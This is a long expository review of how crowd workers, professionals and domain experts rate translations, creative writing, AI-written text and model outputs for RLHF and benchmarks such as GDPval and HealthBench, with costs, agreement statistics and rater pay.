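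The 0 to 6 ratings are a fairer comparison, although the Chinese to English crowd gave one rating per segment and the professionals gave three. The crowd still gave each translation 2,000 ratings. If single ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points and were independent, chance would typically shift the difference between two averages by about 0.05. That could easily change the order of machines a few hundredths of a point apart, but it could not hide the 0.26-point gap that professionals saw between the lower-rated human translation and the best machine.

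For English to German, the published paper lists three crowd ratings per segment, but Freitag and colleagues listed one in their April 2021 preprint. If three is right, the extra ratings may be one reason the crowd did better on this language pair. Another may be that the raters understood the source language better, since good readers of both English and German are probably easier to find on a crowdsourcing platform than good readers of both Chinese and English.

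Professionals also differed from one another. Among the six MQM raters for Chinese to English, the most lenient gave an average of 3.50 points and the strictest 6.27, a wider gap than the one between human and machine translations. This had little effect on the rankings because each rater judged all ten translations of the same documents. Without this design, the rankings could have reflected differences in the raters' strictness instead of differences between the systems.

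### What error marking adds, and what it costs

Professionals could rank systems well with a simple scale, but their scores for single segments correlated with MQM at only about 0.5. Error marking improved agreement between pairs of raters from 0.30 to 0.58 for English to German and from 0.17 to 0.41 for Chinese to English. Part of that improvement may come from how Freitag and colleagues grouped the MQM scores for this comparison. They put every score above 0 and up to 5 in one group, so two raters could find quite different minor errors and still count as agreeing.

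The crowd's ratings and the professionals' simple ratings cost about the same, and MQM cost three times as much. The paper does not give the amounts, but in the preprint Freitag and colleagues cite general MQM guidance of about $1 per segment for three annotators, or $0.33 per judgment. At $1 per segment, their 34,180 translated segments would have cost about $34,000 with MQM and $11,000 with the simple scale.

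The preprint estimates that one MQM rating on each of 951 segments per system gives nearly the same English to German ranking as the full data. Chinese to English needs 3,720 segments, more than the test set contains. At $0.33 per rating, this costs about $310 per system for English to German and $1,230 for Chinese to English. A small evaluation works better when it covers three consecutive sentences from each of many documents, instead of long stretches of a few, and uses the same sentences for every system.

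### Marking errors without classifying them

MQM is expensive partly because raters need training in its categories. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method, ESA, that drops the categories. Raters highlight each error, mark it as minor or major, and then score the whole segment from 0 to 100. Finding the errors first makes them less likely to base the score on a vague impression.

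The researchers tested ESA on 13 English-to-German translations of 207 segments. Eight bilingual speakers and ten translators used ESA, and ten people with MQM experience used MQM. The typical annotator took 34 seconds per segment with ESA and 49 with MQM. The MQM experts earned twice the hourly wage, so an ESA judgment cost about 35% as much as an MQM judgment, mostly because of the lower wage. If ESA annotators earned $30 an hour and MQM experts $60, a judgment would cost $0.28 with ESA and $0.82 with MQM.

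ESA and the study's own MQM ratings each put 94.9% of system pairs in the same order as the MQM ratings from the official 2023 evaluation, which served as the standard. On single segments, the bilingual speakers did almost as well as the translators, with correlations of 0.23 and 0.25 respectively, although the bilingual speakers marked fewer than half as many errors. Professional training in translation may therefore matter less than a good command of both languages, but each group came from a different supplier and the study covered only one language pair.

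The test also showed that two teams of professionals can differ widely in how many errors they mark. The official MQM raters had marked an average of 3.37 errors per segment, while the newly hired MQM raters marked 0.53 in the same translations. The two teams still ranked the systems similarly, because each was about equally strict with all of them, but comparing a score from one team with a score from the other would be of little use.

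The raters also missed some errors. The researchers replaced part of some translations with random words, producing sentences such as "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense." MQM raters marked these errors 76% of the time and ESA raters 56%. ESA raters still scored the altered version below the original in 86% of cases, often without marking the error.

When the same people repeated their work two months later, the Kendall correlation between their first and second scores was higher for MQM (0.21) than for ESA (0.15), although Kocmi and colleagues state that ESA did better on every measure of agreement. Both correlations are low, so a single person's score for a single segment is unreliable with either method.

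### Help from a language model, and several translations at once

Annotators spend much of their time looking for errors. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) had GPT-4 highlight possible errors, and professional translators then corrected the highlights before scoring the translation. The time per marked error fell from 71 seconds to 31, but the time per segment fell only from 58 seconds to 52. The drop per error is therefore mainly due to the larger number of marked errors, which rose from 0.45 to 1.63 per segment. GPT-4 had suggested 1.51 per segment before the translators made corrections.

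Skipping segments in which GPT-4 found no errors saved more, cutting the budget by up to 24% while barely changing the ranking of systems. This works as long as GPT-4 misses few errors and doesn't miss more of them in one system's translations than in another's, which is harder to assume if a similar model wrote one of the translations.

To test whether annotators simply accepted GPT-4's highlighting, the researchers planted nonsense that it left unmarked. Annotators with AI help marked the nonsense 71% of the time, more often than those without. But they scored the damaged version lower than the original in only 76% of cases, compared with 86% without help. Annotators with AI help also agreed with one another more, but they had all started from the same suggestions.

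Raters can also save reading time by judging several translations of the same text together. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professional translators evaluate ten Japanese translations of English texts, one of them by a person. Showing three at a time cut the average time per segment from 77.8 seconds to 53.7, and adding a fourth brought no further gain. Showing three also reduced the average difference between two annotators' scores for the same translation from 20 points to 17 on the 100-point scale.

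Some of the saving may come from less thorough work. Annotators marked 1.5 errors per segment when they saw three translations, compared with 1.9 when they saw one. They also agreed slightly less with their own earlier scores. The ranking of systems was about as stable as with one translation, so the method is better suited to ranking systems than to studying errors in detail.

### Who rates the WMT contest now

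The WMT organisers adopted ESA for most language pairs in 2024. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, list the raters and the average time they took per segment:

| ESA raters in 2024 | Translations | Seconds per segment |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's professional translators and linguists | English to Chinese, Japanese and Hindi | 16.8, 18.9 and 25.7 |
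| Linguists, annotators, researchers and students at Charles University in Prague | English to Czech, Czech to Ukrainian | 25.3 and 15.8 |
| High-performing bilingual workers from Toloka, a crowdsourcing company | English to Russian and Ukrainian | 23.0 and 21.8 |
| Translators with 10 to 25 years' experience, through Iceland's Árni Magnússon Institute | English to Icelandic | 37.8 |

Microsoft and Toloka shared the Spanish ratings. Elsewhere, the findings describe all the raters as professional translators, which does not quite fit the students or the Toloka workers. The Toloka group is better described as a crowd that recruiters selected for language skills and past performance. The organisers had moved away from open crowds but still used crowdsourcing companies.

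They also checked everyone's work, including the professionals'. Twelve of every 100 segments contained planted nonsense, and if an annotator did not score those segments clearly lower, another annotator redid the whole set. In the final data, 96% of the damaged segments scored lower than the originals. Annotators made about 57,000 judgments, averaging 22 seconds each, for a total of roughly 350 hours of work.

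ESA seems to have provided more information per rating. With about 750 ratings per system, the organisers could divide 114 systems into 59 groups of distinguishable quality. A year earlier, about 1,400 ratings per system on a plain 0 to 100 scale had produced 37 groups from the same number of systems. (The findings give the increase as 37%, but it is 59%.) The systems and texts also changed between the two years, so ESA may not explain the whole improvement.

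Budgets still limit how much people can rate. The 2025 contest had 36 teams, and the organisers typically selected 18 systems per language pair for human evaluation, according to *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025). They based the final rank of the others on automatic metrics alone. For 2026, WMT (2026) planned to show raters several translations at once and to choose samples during the evaluation, so that people could assess nearly every system.

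Specialists are still paid more. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), annotators who used ESA earned standard commercial translation rates, while experts who used the study's own, more demanding method earned twice as much per hour. MQM experts received the same premium in the 2024 test of ESA. Professionals can also revise existing error marks instead of starting afresh. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), translators reviewed their own marks, those of colleagues and those of automatic systems, though the researchers could afford to use only news texts.

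Professional raters no longer reliably prefer human translations. Human translations were in the top group for 7 of 11 language pairs in 2024, but *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that they were in the top group for only 6 of 15 in 2025. In the contrastive ESA study, the human Japanese translation ranked third of ten when raters saw three translations at a time, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro and a specialised translation system.

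The change reflects more than machine progress, because the organisers chose harder texts in 2025 and the quality of the human translations varies. In 2024, for example, automatic checks found the Hindi translations weak, and human raters later agreed. Still, as with short stories, whether raters rank the human version first is no longer a sound test of their reliability.

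## Creative writing judged by ordinary readers and trained writers

Crowd workers and experts may disagree about creative writing because their tastes differ, so it is harder to tell whether one group has missed something than it is with factual claims or translations.

### Guessing who wrote a text

Judges can be scored on whether they correctly identify a story as written by a person or a program. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked 780 Mechanical Turk workers to make this judgment. Each worker read five stories, five news articles or five recipes, some written by people and the rest by either GPT-2 or GPT-3. The workers were in the United States and had over 1,000 approved HITs and an approval rate above 95%. They earned $1.25 for the five passages, or $0.25 per passage, before Amazon's fee.

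Workers who saw GPT-2's text were right 57.9% of the time, and those who saw GPT-3's were right 49.9%, no better than chance. Accuracy fell most for stories, from 62% to 48%. Workers were about equally confident with both models, choosing "definitely" for roughly half of the passages. Krippendorff's alpha for the GPT-3 groups was between 0 and 0.05.

The researchers classified the reasons in 150 of the explanations from workers who had seen GPT-3's text. Form, such as spelling, grammar and style, accounted for 47% of the reasons, and content for 25%. The rest were beliefs about what machines can do. One worker thought a human had written a GPT-3 story about a pirate who would rather be at home with his wife and son, reasoning that a machine wouldn't understand such a wish. Workers also drew opposite conclusions from the same evidence, with some taking spelling mistakes as a sign of a human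 author and others as a sign of a machine.

Clark and colleagues then tried three kinds of brief training on 1,170 other workers, all of whom saw GPT-3's text.

| Training before the task | Pay per worker | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.25 | 50% |
| Written advice on what to look for | $1.25 | 52% |
| Three practice passages with answers | $1.75 | 55% |
| Three practice pairs, one human and one machine | $2.25 | 53% |

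Only the practice passages produced a significant improvement, and only when the researchers combined all three kinds of text. The passages also changed what workers paid attention to, with content rising to 50% of the reasons they gave. But a gain of five percentage points is too small to justify paying 40% more.

Carelessness is unlikely to be the main cause of the low accuracy, because the researchers had already rejected 18.6% of participants, mostly for explanations that were copied, vague or inconsistent with their answers. The remaining workers had read enough to give a reason, but they often relied on clues that no longer distinguished human writing from machine writing.

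### The same passages, two groups of judges

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared the preferences of trained writers and general readers on the same pairs of excerpts.

The human excerpts came from 28 writers, all but one of them students or graduates of Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing. They earned $75 for each excerpt of up to 450 words, written in the style of one of 50 well-known authors, such as Han Kang or Margaret Atwood. Three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions and the same 20 sample passages as the writers. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o for 30 of the authors, training a separate copy on each author's books.

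Judges saw one human and one AI excerpt without being told which was which. They chose either the better-written excerpt or, when also shown the author's original passage, the one closer to its style. They had to explain each choice.

| | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Recruited from | MFA programmes | Prolific |
| Number | 28 | 516 |
| Pay | $7.50 per quality comparison, $10 per style comparison | About $15 an hour |
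| Judges per pair | 3 | 19, or 21 for fine-tuned models |

The trained judges had written the human excerpts, but none judged their own. The general readers had college degrees, were born in the United States or the United Kingdom, and had a 100% approval rate on Prolific.

The next table lists how often each group chose the AI excerpt, with Fleiss' kappa for agreement within the group.

| Question and type of AI text | Trained writers | Kappa | General readers | Kappa |
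|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better written, prompted models | 27% | 0.41 | 57% | 0.08 |
| Closer in style, prompted models | 29% | 0.58 | 51% | 0.10 |
| Better written, fine-tuned model | 58% | 0.67 | 70% | 0.12 |
| Closer in style, fine-tuned model | 74% | 0.54 | 80% | 0.26 |

The paper mainly reports odds ratios, which make the preferences look stronger. For the quality of the prompted models' writing, the trained writers' ratio was 0.13, and the paper describes ratios of this size as six- to eight-fold preferences for human text. But the ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one, so if judges choose the AI excerpt with probability p, it equals

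(p / (1 − p))²

A ratio of 0.13 therefore means that p is about 27%, so the writers chose the human excerpt 2.8 times as often as the AI one. The table's percentages for prompted models come from this formula, which also gives the percentages the paper reports for the fine-tuned model.

Ordinary readers and trained writers reached opposite verdicts on how well the prompted models wrote. Both groups preferred the fine-tuned model's excerpts, ordinary readers by a wider margin. Chakrabarty and colleagues also state that agreement among the trained writers rose with fine-tuning, but it rose only for quality and fell from 0.58 to 0.54 for style.

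The style question is less a matter of taste, because the judges could see the original passage. For the prompted models, trained writers usually found the human imitation closer to the original's style, while general readers were evenly split and hardly agreed with one another. Many general readers probably missed differences that the writers noticed. When fine-tuning made the likeness stronger, general readers noticed it too and chose the AI excerpt 80% of the time.

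When judging quality, trained writers were less likely to choose a prompted excerpt if Pangram, a program that detects AI text, had given it a high score. The density of clichés accounted for about 16% of this effect. General readers did not mark such text down. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of those from fine-tuned models, and the trained writers' aversion largely disappeared after fine-tuning.

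Both verdicts come from an unusual comparison, in which the human writers worked from 20 sample passages while the fine-tuned model was trained on each author's complete works. All the texts were short imitations, so the results may not apply to original stories or whole novels. The trained judges came from a few similar programmes, which may be one reason they agreed.

### What low agreement means for the price

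Chakrabarty and colleagues expected low agreement among general readers because literary tastes vary. Careless answers would also lower kappa, and the main check on speed was lenient. The researchers excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison, but reading two 450-word excerpts in that time would require a speed of 1,800 words a minute. Still, if 80% of all choices on style went to the fine-tuned model, at most 40% of them were random, because random choices split evenly.

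Readers who agree only slightly can still give a stable average if there are enough of them. For k judges with a kappa of κ, the Spearman–Brown formula estimates how strongly their average verdicts would correlate with those of k other judges of the same kind:

kκ / (1 + (k − 1)κ)

The two panels were about equally consistent in judging the quality of the prompted models' writing, at 0.68 for three trained writers and 0.62 for 19 general readers.

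The two groups may also have cost about the same. Three trained writers cost $22.50 per pair. If a general reader needed five minutes to read two excerpts and write an explanation, each comparison cost $1.25, and 19 comparisons cost about $24 before Prolific's fee. Five minutes is my estimate, since Chakrabarty and colleagues don't report how long readers took. If it is roughly right, neither group was much cheaper than the other, and a researcher could choose between them according to whose opinion mattered.

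### What each group looks for

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, analysed the judges' explanations in a companion study with the same 28 writers and 131 general readers from Prolific. General readers mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity, and often preferred an excerpt because it was easier to follow. Trained writers discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and sentence structure. Their explanations were more detailed, but that doesn't make their preferences more correct.

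A few weeks after the evaluation, 21 of the writers took part in hour-long interviews and learned that they had sometimes preferred AI excerpts. Many then said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing, and some questioned their own expertise.

Other research also suggests that trained and general readers value different things. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) combined five earlier collections containing 1,471 stories and the ratings of 101 readers. It modelled each reader's preferences using 17 measurable features, such as sentence length and variety of vocabulary, then grouped the readers by which features best predicted their preferences. Readability and rich vocabulary mattered more in one group, made up mostly of general readers, while themes, rhetorical variety and changes of emotional tone mattered more in the other, which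 was mostly experts. Literature students were spread across both.

The evidence is weaker than it looks because the general readers and the experts read different stories. Business students preferred the AI text in 57.59% of comparisons, but they were comparing it with film synopses by average writers. Critics preferred GPT-4's synopses to those of the novelist Patricio Pron only 13.12% of the time, and another group of experts chose AI stories over ones from *The New Yorker* just 2.16% of the time. Some of the difference that Marco and colleagues attribute to the readers may therefore come from the texts. The study by Chakrabarty and colleagues avoids this problem because both groups judged the same pairs.

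### Practice or credentials

If trained writers dislike text that a detection program recognises as AI-written, they may be able to recognise it themselves. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) tested whether freelancers from Upwork could do this. They used 300 non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words, half from American newspapers and magazines and half written by language models given the same headlines. Freelancers earned $2 per article, plus bonuses, for labelling it as human or AI and writing a paragraph explaining why.

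Four of the nine freelancers had never used language models or didn't use them for writing. On the first 60 articles they were right 52.5% of the time, about the same as Clark's Mechanical Turk workers. The other five often used language models for writing or editing, and their average accuracy was 94.7%. The less accurate group included a writer with a doctorate or professional degree, an English tutor who also worked as a copywriter and author, and someone in finance or operations who used chatbots daily but not for writing.

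The less experienced freelancers made much the same mistakes as the Mechanical Turk workers. They treated any unusual word as a sign of AI and expected people to write more grammatically than machines. The experienced freelancers knew which words the models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial", and that people make more grammatical errors.

This suggests that relevant practice mattered more than credentials, but the experienced group had also passed a strict test. After one frequent user did very well in a pilot, the researchers recruited ten more people with similar backgrounds. These candidates first judged five articles that had fooled most of the pilot group. Five of them got at least four right and went on to the full set of 60, where four reached the required 90%. The other six failed despite having similar experience. The main text mentions only the four who passed, which makes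 experience look like a more reliable sign of skill than it was.

The score on the first 60 articles is also inflated, because the researchers had used those articles to choose the experts. The other 240 are a fairer test, and on those the five experts' majority vote was wrong only once.

Individual experts were less reliable. One copyeditor with a master's degree had passed the test with exactly 54 of 60 correct, but later recognised only 5 of 30 articles by o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model, and none of the 30 that the researchers had instructed it to make more human. The copyeditor had treated contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-pro used both. Experts therefore need to be retested when the model changes.

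With bonuses, each judgment cost $2.82, so a five-person verdict cost about $14 per article. A researcher also spent 20 hours communicating with the freelancers. The better of two versions of Pangram made only five mistakes on the same 300 articles, so Russell and colleagues suggest using people mainly when an accusation, such as one of plagiarism, needs a detailed explanation.

Recognising AI text is a different skill from judging its quality, and can interfere with it. Chakrabarty and Dhillon concealed who had written each excerpt because people tend to be biased about writing they know to be AI-generated. But experienced judges are more likely than inexperienced ones to recognise the style anyway, and may then mark the text down for its origin as well as its faults.

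### A writing panel with a scoring guide

Experts can agree closely about generated writing if they receive detailed instructions. For *RAVEL*, a study of how language models plan, draft and revise text, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) hired 36 people they describe as experts in writing. All had at least a bachelor's degree, and 23 were studying for a master's or doctorate. Most came from subjects such as literature, history and journalism, but seven came from engineering fields, including computer science.

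Two people scored each of the nine texts written for each of 200 writing tasks, on a scale from 1 to 5, and their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.71. By comparison, agreement among the teachers who rated GPT-2's stories had an alpha of about zero for both grammar and likability.

The panel's qualifications probably explain only part of this agreement. The researchers also trained the raters. For one task, filling in a missing passage, the published guide used a sample answer to set the standard for a score of 4 and required a specific fault, such as a factual error or a contradiction, for any score below 3. The texts also included practical genres such as reports and contracts, and the models ranged from very weak to very strong, which makes it easier to agree on scores.

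The sample texts helped a language model that Feng and colleagues used as a judge. Its choice between two complete texts matched the human raters' preference 92% of the time with a sample text and 56% without one, which is barely better than chance. The researchers didn't run the same comparison with people, but a shared example could help them in a similar way.

The panel received $10 for nine scores, or $1.11 per score, so two scores per text cost $2.22. Chiang and Lee paid teachers less, at $0.70 per short story, but many of the panel's texts were longer. The reference texts for English tasks that required a complete text averaged around 1,200 words. Reading nine texts of that length takes about 45 minutes, so the pay was at most about $13 an hour, which is low for someone hired as an expert.

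A strict guide also changes what the scores mean. Raters who compare every text with the same example will agree more, but they may score an original text lower than an unguided reader would because it differs from the example.

### Whose judgment should count

The argument for experts is that they notice faults other readers miss. It is most convincing when there is a right answer, as when professional translators catch a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning. For creative writing, a better argument is that experts who read many texts notice repetition. Russell and colleagues found that 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's included someone called Emily or Sarah. An editor who reads 50 such articles will soon tire of both names, but a person who reads only one has no reason to object. Choosing between two short excerpts can't reveal this fault, so general readers might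 like a model's stories individually and still be bored by the tenth. None of these studies followed readers for long enough to find out.

The opposing argument is that writing meant for the public should please the public. Chakrabarty and colleagues consider their general readers more representative of book buyers than MFA graduates are, and on that view the experts' dislike of clichés is only one group's preference. They also cite a blind *New York Times* quiz from 2026 in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI text. Marco and colleagues doubt that there is a single standard of good writing.

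General readers from Prolific are only a rough substitute for a book's real audience. Chakrabarty and colleagues don't list reading literary fiction among their entry requirements, although most of the imitated authors write it. Preferring an anonymous excerpt also differs from buying a novel with a name on the cover. The researchers acknowledge that readers might choose differently if they knew a machine had written the text, or if the AI version were cheaper.

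A company choosing a model for a bedtime-story app should therefore ask parents and children who might use it, and ask them about several stories instead of one. MFA graduates could help identify why the stories feel alike or which clichés to remove. They are also better than ordinary readers at judging whether a passage captures a particular author's style, at least when the likeness is faint. A literary magazine's readers may share the experts' taste, so a trained panel could judge both what those readers would like and what needs fixing.

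Clark and colleagues would replace many general ratings with tests of whether a text is useful. For example, a reader can follow a generated recipe or try to continue a generated story, which requires more attention than scoring it. But such tests need willing participants. When the researchers asked Mechanical Turk workers to rewrite passages to sound more human, fewer than 30% stayed with the task, and the researchers rejected more than half of the work.

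*Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (2025), a study of very short fiction in Spanish, found that judgments varied with expertise and reading habits. It recommends having experts apply literary standards and general readers judge accessibility and engagement. This works best if researchers report the two sets of results separately. Trained writers chose the prompted models' excerpts as better written 27% of the time and general readers 57%, so the average of 42% is 15 points away from each group's figure.

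## Rater pools hired by AI companies, from contractors to physicians

The studies so far mostly hired raters for a single experiment. Companies that build language models need judgments continually, because they use them to train models as well as to test them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare answers to the same request, and a second program called a reward model learns to predict their choices. The company then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A bad habit that the raters share can therefore end up in the finished model.

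For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI trained a model to write summaries using labels bought from Scale AI, a firm that recruits and manages annotators. The labelers liked summaries that copied sentences from the source, and the trained model copied heavily. Scale AI had checked its workers mainly with questions on which several of its own trusted labelers agreed, which can't reveal a preference that the trusted labelers share. When choosing the best of four summaries of a Reddit post, two labelers agreed 46% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

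### OpenAI's contractors, 2020 to 2022

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tried again with much closer supervision. They hired labelers through Upwork and the labeling services Scale AI and Lionbridge, and had them choose the better of two summaries. They trained everyone with detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room, gave regular feedback and kept checking how often labelers agreed with the researchers. Most batches also repeated a comparison between the same two sources of summaries, so the researchers could detect drifting standards if labelers began to prefer one source more often than before.

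The labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so these figures correspond to kappas of about 0.54 and 0.46, compared with 0.28 for the labelers in the 2019 project. The margins of error overlap, so the labelers agreed with the researchers about as well as the researchers agreed with one another, and more training would probably have helped little.

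Some comparisons have no clear winner. In one post, a bride-to-be worried that shopping for a wedding dress without her mother would make her cry and offend her future mother-in-law. One summary covered more of the post but included a false claim that she had doubts about trying on dresses. The other was accurate but covered only the crying and the mother-in-law. Four labelers chose the first summary and three chose the second.

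Stiennon and colleagues also tried leaving out the labelers who agreed least with others, but this did not make the reward model more accurate. Low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones, but including them was still better than discarding them.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar arrangement for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI passed a screening test, then wrote example answers and ranked the model's outputs, with a chat room for questions. They agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, which came from the same suppliers but didn't take the test, only evaluated the finished models and agreed 77.3% of the time. The test therefore doesn't seem to have made the contractors agree more, although the two groups may have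 judged different outputs. Both groups preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor, GPT-3, at about the same rate.

For *WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI paid contractors by the hour to compare answers that a model had written after searching the web. Ten people from Upwork supplied about a quarter of the data, and 46 from Surge AI, another annotation firm, supplied the rest. Most had at least an undergraduate degree. The researchers did about 100 of the tasks themselves and gave the same ones to every contractor, to compare them all with the same standard. Contractors agreed with the researchers 74% of the time and with one another 73% of the time. The five most active contractors provided about half of the data, and work on Mechanical Turk is similarly concentrated among a few people.

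### Lighter vetting at Anthropic, stricter tests at Meta

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, supervised its raters much less for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). It hired people on Mechanical Turk and Upwork to chat with a model and choose the better of two replies. The researchers guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also judge well, so they selected workers by reading their conversations and measured agreement only afterwards.

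Workers and researchers agreed about 63% of the time. After correcting for chance, that is about half the agreement in OpenAI's summary project. Supervision probably explains only part of the gap, because an open-ended conversation is harder to judge than a summary of a short post. The team also found it easier to encourage careful work on Upwork, where it could pay by the hour instead of by the task.

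Meta gave prospective *Llama 2* (2023) annotators four tests. The first took 50 minutes and covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. The second had 42 questions on sensitive topics, ranking and writing, and candidates had to match Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers. In the third, they graded and ranked answers to 31 questions and passed if they agreed with the team on more than 26. In the fourth, they wrote responses to at least six prompts and needed an average score above 4.

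If the questions in the third test were similar to real comparisons, someone who agreed with the team 73% of the time, as OpenAI's researchers did with one another, would pass only about one time in 20. Meta may have chosen clearer questions, however.

### An hour or more per judgment

As models improved, OpenAI needed judges who could evaluate professional work. The tasks in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) came from 44 occupations and called for products such as spreadsheets, slide decks and design files. The experts needed at least four years' experience in the occupation and a record of promotion and management responsibility. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. They averaged 14 years' experience.

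Graders compared a model's work with that of a human professional from their own occupation, without being told which was which. Some could probably guess, since OpenAI's models used many dashes and xAI's Grok occasionally named itself. Grading a task for the first time took an average of 109 minutes, about a quarter of the time a professional needed to do the task. Patwardhan and colleagues value this time at $86, or about $47 an hour, based on median wages, but acknowledge that such experienced graders would cost more.

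Each model attempted 220 tasks three times, and three experts graded each attempt, for 1,980 comparisons per model. At $86 per comparison, grading one model would cost about $170,000. The real figure was probably lower, because experts could rank several outputs together and didn't need to study a familiar task again.

Experts agreed with each other on 71% of comparisons. When other experts reviewed the cases in which GPT-5 had lost to the human, about 23% of their ratings favoured GPT-5. OpenAI also trained an automatic grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time. The grader could not grade every task, and Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts.

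### Physicians with a checklist

HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of answers to health questions, gives physicians the narrower job of deciding whether an answer meets a written criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these yes/no judgments by 186 of the project's 262 physicians. Exactly two physicians judged nearly every pairing of an answer with a criterion.

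The physicians agreed on 77.5% of cases, which gives a kappa of only about 0.37 because they marked 77% of criteria as met. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 items but had a higher kappa of 0.51 because their yes and no answers were more evenly balanced.

Companies and researchers then use a language model for most of the checking. OpenAI used GPT-4.1 for HealthBench and measured its agreement with physicians by macro F1, which weights met and unmet criteria equally and equals 1 for a perfect match. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, while the physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against one another, depending on the theme. The graders tested for *JHealthBench-L* scored slightly lower on English cases, at 0.667 to 0.674 against physicians whose own agreement was 0.728.

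An automatic grader can match physicians overall but judge a particular criterion, such as safety, poorly. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison in which the best of five language models reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. It recommends checking an automatic grader against physicians separately for each criterion. Physicians also still write the checklists used for grading. The newer HealthBench Professional has 525 conversations with clinicians, each with its own physician-written criteria, according to *InclusionMed* (2026).

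### Why physicians disagree

Borgohain and Mariathas found little sign that a few unusually strict or careless physicians caused the disagreement. Removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Judging within one's own specialty made no detectable difference either, but the researchers had to infer specialties from the cases each physician received, so they could easily have missed an effect.

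Missing information mattered more. An earlier panel of physicians had labelled some questions ambiguous or lacking context, and others uncertain because medicine has no settled answer to them.

| Type of question | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| No notable uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Uncertain medicine only | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

If a question about a child's fever omits the child's age, two physicians may assume different ages and judge the same advice differently. Adding the age costs far less than hiring another physician. However, labels for this kind of missing context explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

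Physicians can disagree about whether an answer is complete. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compared 90 Chinese physicians, mostly residents, with 45 others, mostly attending physicians, on 82,500 matched decisions. The hard cases often involved plausible answers that left something unstated, such as when to seek emergency care or which medicines to avoid. One physician may accept an answer that only implies this advice, while another may require it to be stated.

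Physicians may also disagree with themselves. None of the HealthBench physicians judged the same case twice, so nobody knows how often they would have changed their minds. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-read borderline breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

Their headline figure, however, overstates the noise in physicians' judgments. They attribute 2.4% of the variation in yes/no verdicts to physicians' general strictness and 15.8% to the criteria, and treat the remaining 81.8% as noise in judging particular cases. But their model has no term for real differences between answers, so the remainder includes them. When two physicians disagree on 22% of cases, disagreement contributes 0.22 / 2 = 0.11 to a total variance of 0.18, or about 61%. The other 39% comes from differences between cases on which physicians agree.

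### What recruitment firms pay

AI companies now find many of their specialists through firms such as Mercor and Surge AI. A *Financial Times* profile of Mercor, summarised by Ben's Bites, describes about 30,000 experts who earn an average of $95 an hour, with up to $375 for radiologists. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* gives Mercor's reported average for October 2026 as $110. Advertised rates vary widely:

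| Work | Advertised hourly rate |
|---|---|
| Civil rights attorneys | up to $400 |
| Law, medicine and finance at Surge AI | $300 |
| Condensed-matter specialists | up to $170 |
| Software engineers | up to $120 |
| Law, medicine and finance at Volga Partners | $24 |

PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) also reports the rate for attorneys. The figures for Surge AI and Volga Partners come from *The AI Training Rate Card*, a tracker run by the job board AITraining.jobs, and are medians for jobs open to US residents on 4 December 2026. A high advertised rate doesn't guarantee many paid hours, and EconoTimes points out that the listings don't show how common such work is.

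Contractors receive 60% to 70% of Mercor's gross revenue, according to Sacra, which researches private companies. At that share, a client would pay about $157 to $183 for an average hour, for which the specialist receives $110. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports gross revenue of $614 million for the first half of the year, about 91% of it from companies that make AI models. The contractors' share of that revenue would be $2.0 to $2.4 million a day, which is consistent with the figure of about $2 million reported by the *Financial Times*.

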